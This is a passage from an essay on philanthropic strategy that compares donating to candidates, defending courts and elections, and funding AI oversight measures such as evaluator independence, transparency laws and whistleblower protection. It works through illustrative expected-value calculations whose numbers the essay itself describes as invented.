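The case for giving directly to candidates rests on an unusual form of neglectedness. Nobody may give a federal candidate more than $7,000 per election cycle, half for the primary and half for the general election. Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who provides most of the funding for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), therefore can't give a candidate more than a well-paid professional can. Candidates also pay less for advertisements than outside groups do.

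Brennan admits that nobody knows what it costs to change a vote. Money can even backfire. Carrick Flynn, an earlier candidate with ties to effective altruism, may have lost support because so much outside money from the cryptocurrency company FTX made him look like its candidate. One reader objected that the essay never compares a political donation with a gift to an AI safety group or a malaria charity. That comparison isn't possible without a rough cost per vote, so Brennan's case is strong on neglectedness but weak on tractability.

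### The cost of taking sides

Brennan makes an exception for people who could work in the Trump administration, arguing that they shouldn't donate to its opponents because donations are public and may keep them from being hired, and they could do more good inside. AI safety organisations have the same problem, because they want to advise whoever governs, and a government may stop listening to groups that oppose it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the penalty can be worse than being ignored.

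One reply is that access to officials is worth little if they can no longer act. Suppose officials listen to a neutral group 60 percent of the time and to an openly hostile one 20 percent of the time. A healthy agency manages to act on good advice 50 percent of the time, and an eroded one 10 percent. With a healthy agency, the neutral group gets results 30 percent of the time and the hostile group 10 percent, so hostility lowers a group's success rate by 20 points. With an eroded agency, the figures are 6 and 2 percent, and hostility lowers the rate by only 4 points.

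That is still not a reason for every group to join the opposition. Suppose the agency is equally likely to stay healthy or to erode, and that one group's open opposition raises its chance of staying healthy from 50 to 55 percent, which is generous. The group's own chance of getting results falls from 18 to 6.4 percent. But a healthier agency also helps the other groups that advise it, and each neutral group's chance rises by 1.2 percentage points. With ten such groups, the combined gain of 12 points slightly exceeds the loss of 11.6. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests a division of labour in which groups with good access protect that access and groups with little to lose speak out.

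Neutrality also has a limit, because a group that keeps quiet about the dismissal of AI testers so it can go on advising them will soon have no testers left to advise. Defending the testers needn't be partisan, since the House committee voted unanimously to give their centre a basis in law. Groups lose far less access by supporting a bill like that than by endorsing candidates.

### Broad work and overlapping work

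Broad work defends elections, the press and courts in general, which strengthens everything a government does, including how it handles AI. Overlapping work strengthens only the institutions that AI oversight directly depends on, so it counts as both institutional defence and AI safety.

The case for broad work is strongest when transformative AI is still far off and the main fear is that a leader will use it to keep power permanently. A technical agency can't stop a president whom courts and voters have failed to stop. Broad work also reduces the harm erosion does now to people who will never deal with AI regulation. But the field is crowded, much of it is partisan, and the experiments have found few methods with lasting effects.

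Overlapping work comes in at least three kinds, and each has its own best case.

**Legal independence and staffing for AI evaluators** matter most if the risk is that nobody in government will recognise a dangerous model. The evaluators are small bodies, so a few experts make a difference. A foundation generally can't pay a federal agency's salaries, but it can fund fellowships, help to draft bills and pay outside scientists to check results. After the FTC ruling, a law probably can't protect an agency's head from dismissal, but it can set the agency's duties and require it to publish its findings.

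Transparency laws are most valuable where evaluators are weak, because they give facts to journalists, courts and researchers as well as to one agency. California's investigators, for example, learned of far more incidents at OpenAI than the public knew about. States can pass such laws without federal action, though Congress could override them.

The case for whistleblower protection is strongest when a few people inside companies make the crucial decisions. An employee may know about a hidden loyalty or a suppressed test months before any official does. Protection costs the government little and doesn't require a large agency, but it requires a court that will order a company to reinstate or compensate the employee. Overlapping work therefore cannot completely replace broad work. If officials and companies routinely ignored judges, all three kinds would lose much of their force.

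None of the experiments on voters tested overlapping work. The case for such work rests on the small size of the field and on reasoning about how oversight works, with some evidence from the aid programmes for good governance.

### One funder's decision

Suppose a foundation has one grant to make. It uses the figures from the earlier comparison of D + dV, in which a good transition is worth 1,000,000 units and erosion does 100 units of harm now and lowers the chance of a good transition by 0.1 percentage points. The foundation guesses that weaker AI oversight accounts for 0.04 percentage points of that drop, a loss of 400 units, and that weaker courts and elections account for the other 0.06, a loss of 600.

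The foundation is considering these grants:

- **AI safety research** would cut the risk of a bad transition by 0.01 points, worth 100. If the field is already well funded, the grant would cut it by only 0.001 points, worth 10.
- **A campaign for AI oversight**, covering evaluators, transparency and whistleblowers, would raise the chance of a good law by 10 percentage points. The law would undo half the loss of 400, so the grant is worth 20 before any allowance for delay. It would take a year to have an effect.
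- **Work on courts and elections** would undo 0.2 percent of the damage to them, but would take four years.

The foundation then allows for the chance that AI arrives before the work has any effect. If the median wait for AI is 3 years, the chance that it won't have arrived is 79 percent after one year and 40 percent after four. If the median wait is 24 years, these chances are 97 and 89 percent. The research figures already allow for timing, and the present harm counts in full.

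| Value of the grant | AI 3 years away | AI 24 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, neglected field | 100 | 100 |
| Safety research, well-funded field | 10 | 10 |
| AI oversight | 16 | 19 |
| Courts and elections | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Safety research ranks first by a wide margin if it is neglected, and the campaign for AI oversight ranks first if safety research is well funded. Work on courts and elections ranks last in every case. If transformative AI is 3 years away, one grant would have to undo almost 5 percent of the damage to courts and elections to match the oversight campaign, and nothing in the experiments or the aid studies suggests that this is likely. A partisan grant could do more harm than good. If the foundation's other policy work is worth 200 and loses 1 percent of its value because officials stop listening, the loss of 2 is larger than the grant's benefit.

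Almost every input is a guess, including the value of a good transition, the harm from erosion, how that harm divides between AI oversight and everything else, and what each grant would achieve. The timing percentages depend on the same assumptions as the earlier model of recovery. The evidence on voters and aid supports a small figure for courts and elections, but not 0.2 percent in particular.

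The ranking is also fragile. If the campaign raised the chance of a good law by 5 points instead of 10, it would be worth about 8 on the short timeline, less than research in a well-funded field. It would also rank below that research if the foundation thought erosion was only 60 percent likely to lower the chance of a good transition and 40 percent likely to raise it by the same amount, since the campaign's value would then fall from 16 to about 3.

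The foundation can improve its 10-point guess at little expense. The figure must be the amount by which its own grant raises the bill's chance of passing, not the chance itself. A unanimous committee vote suggests that a bill has a decent chance, but it may also mean that the bill would pass without help. Before deciding, the foundation could ask the bill's sponsors whether they are held up by a lack of votes, technical advice or time on the House floor. A grant can supply technical advice much more easily than votes or floor time.
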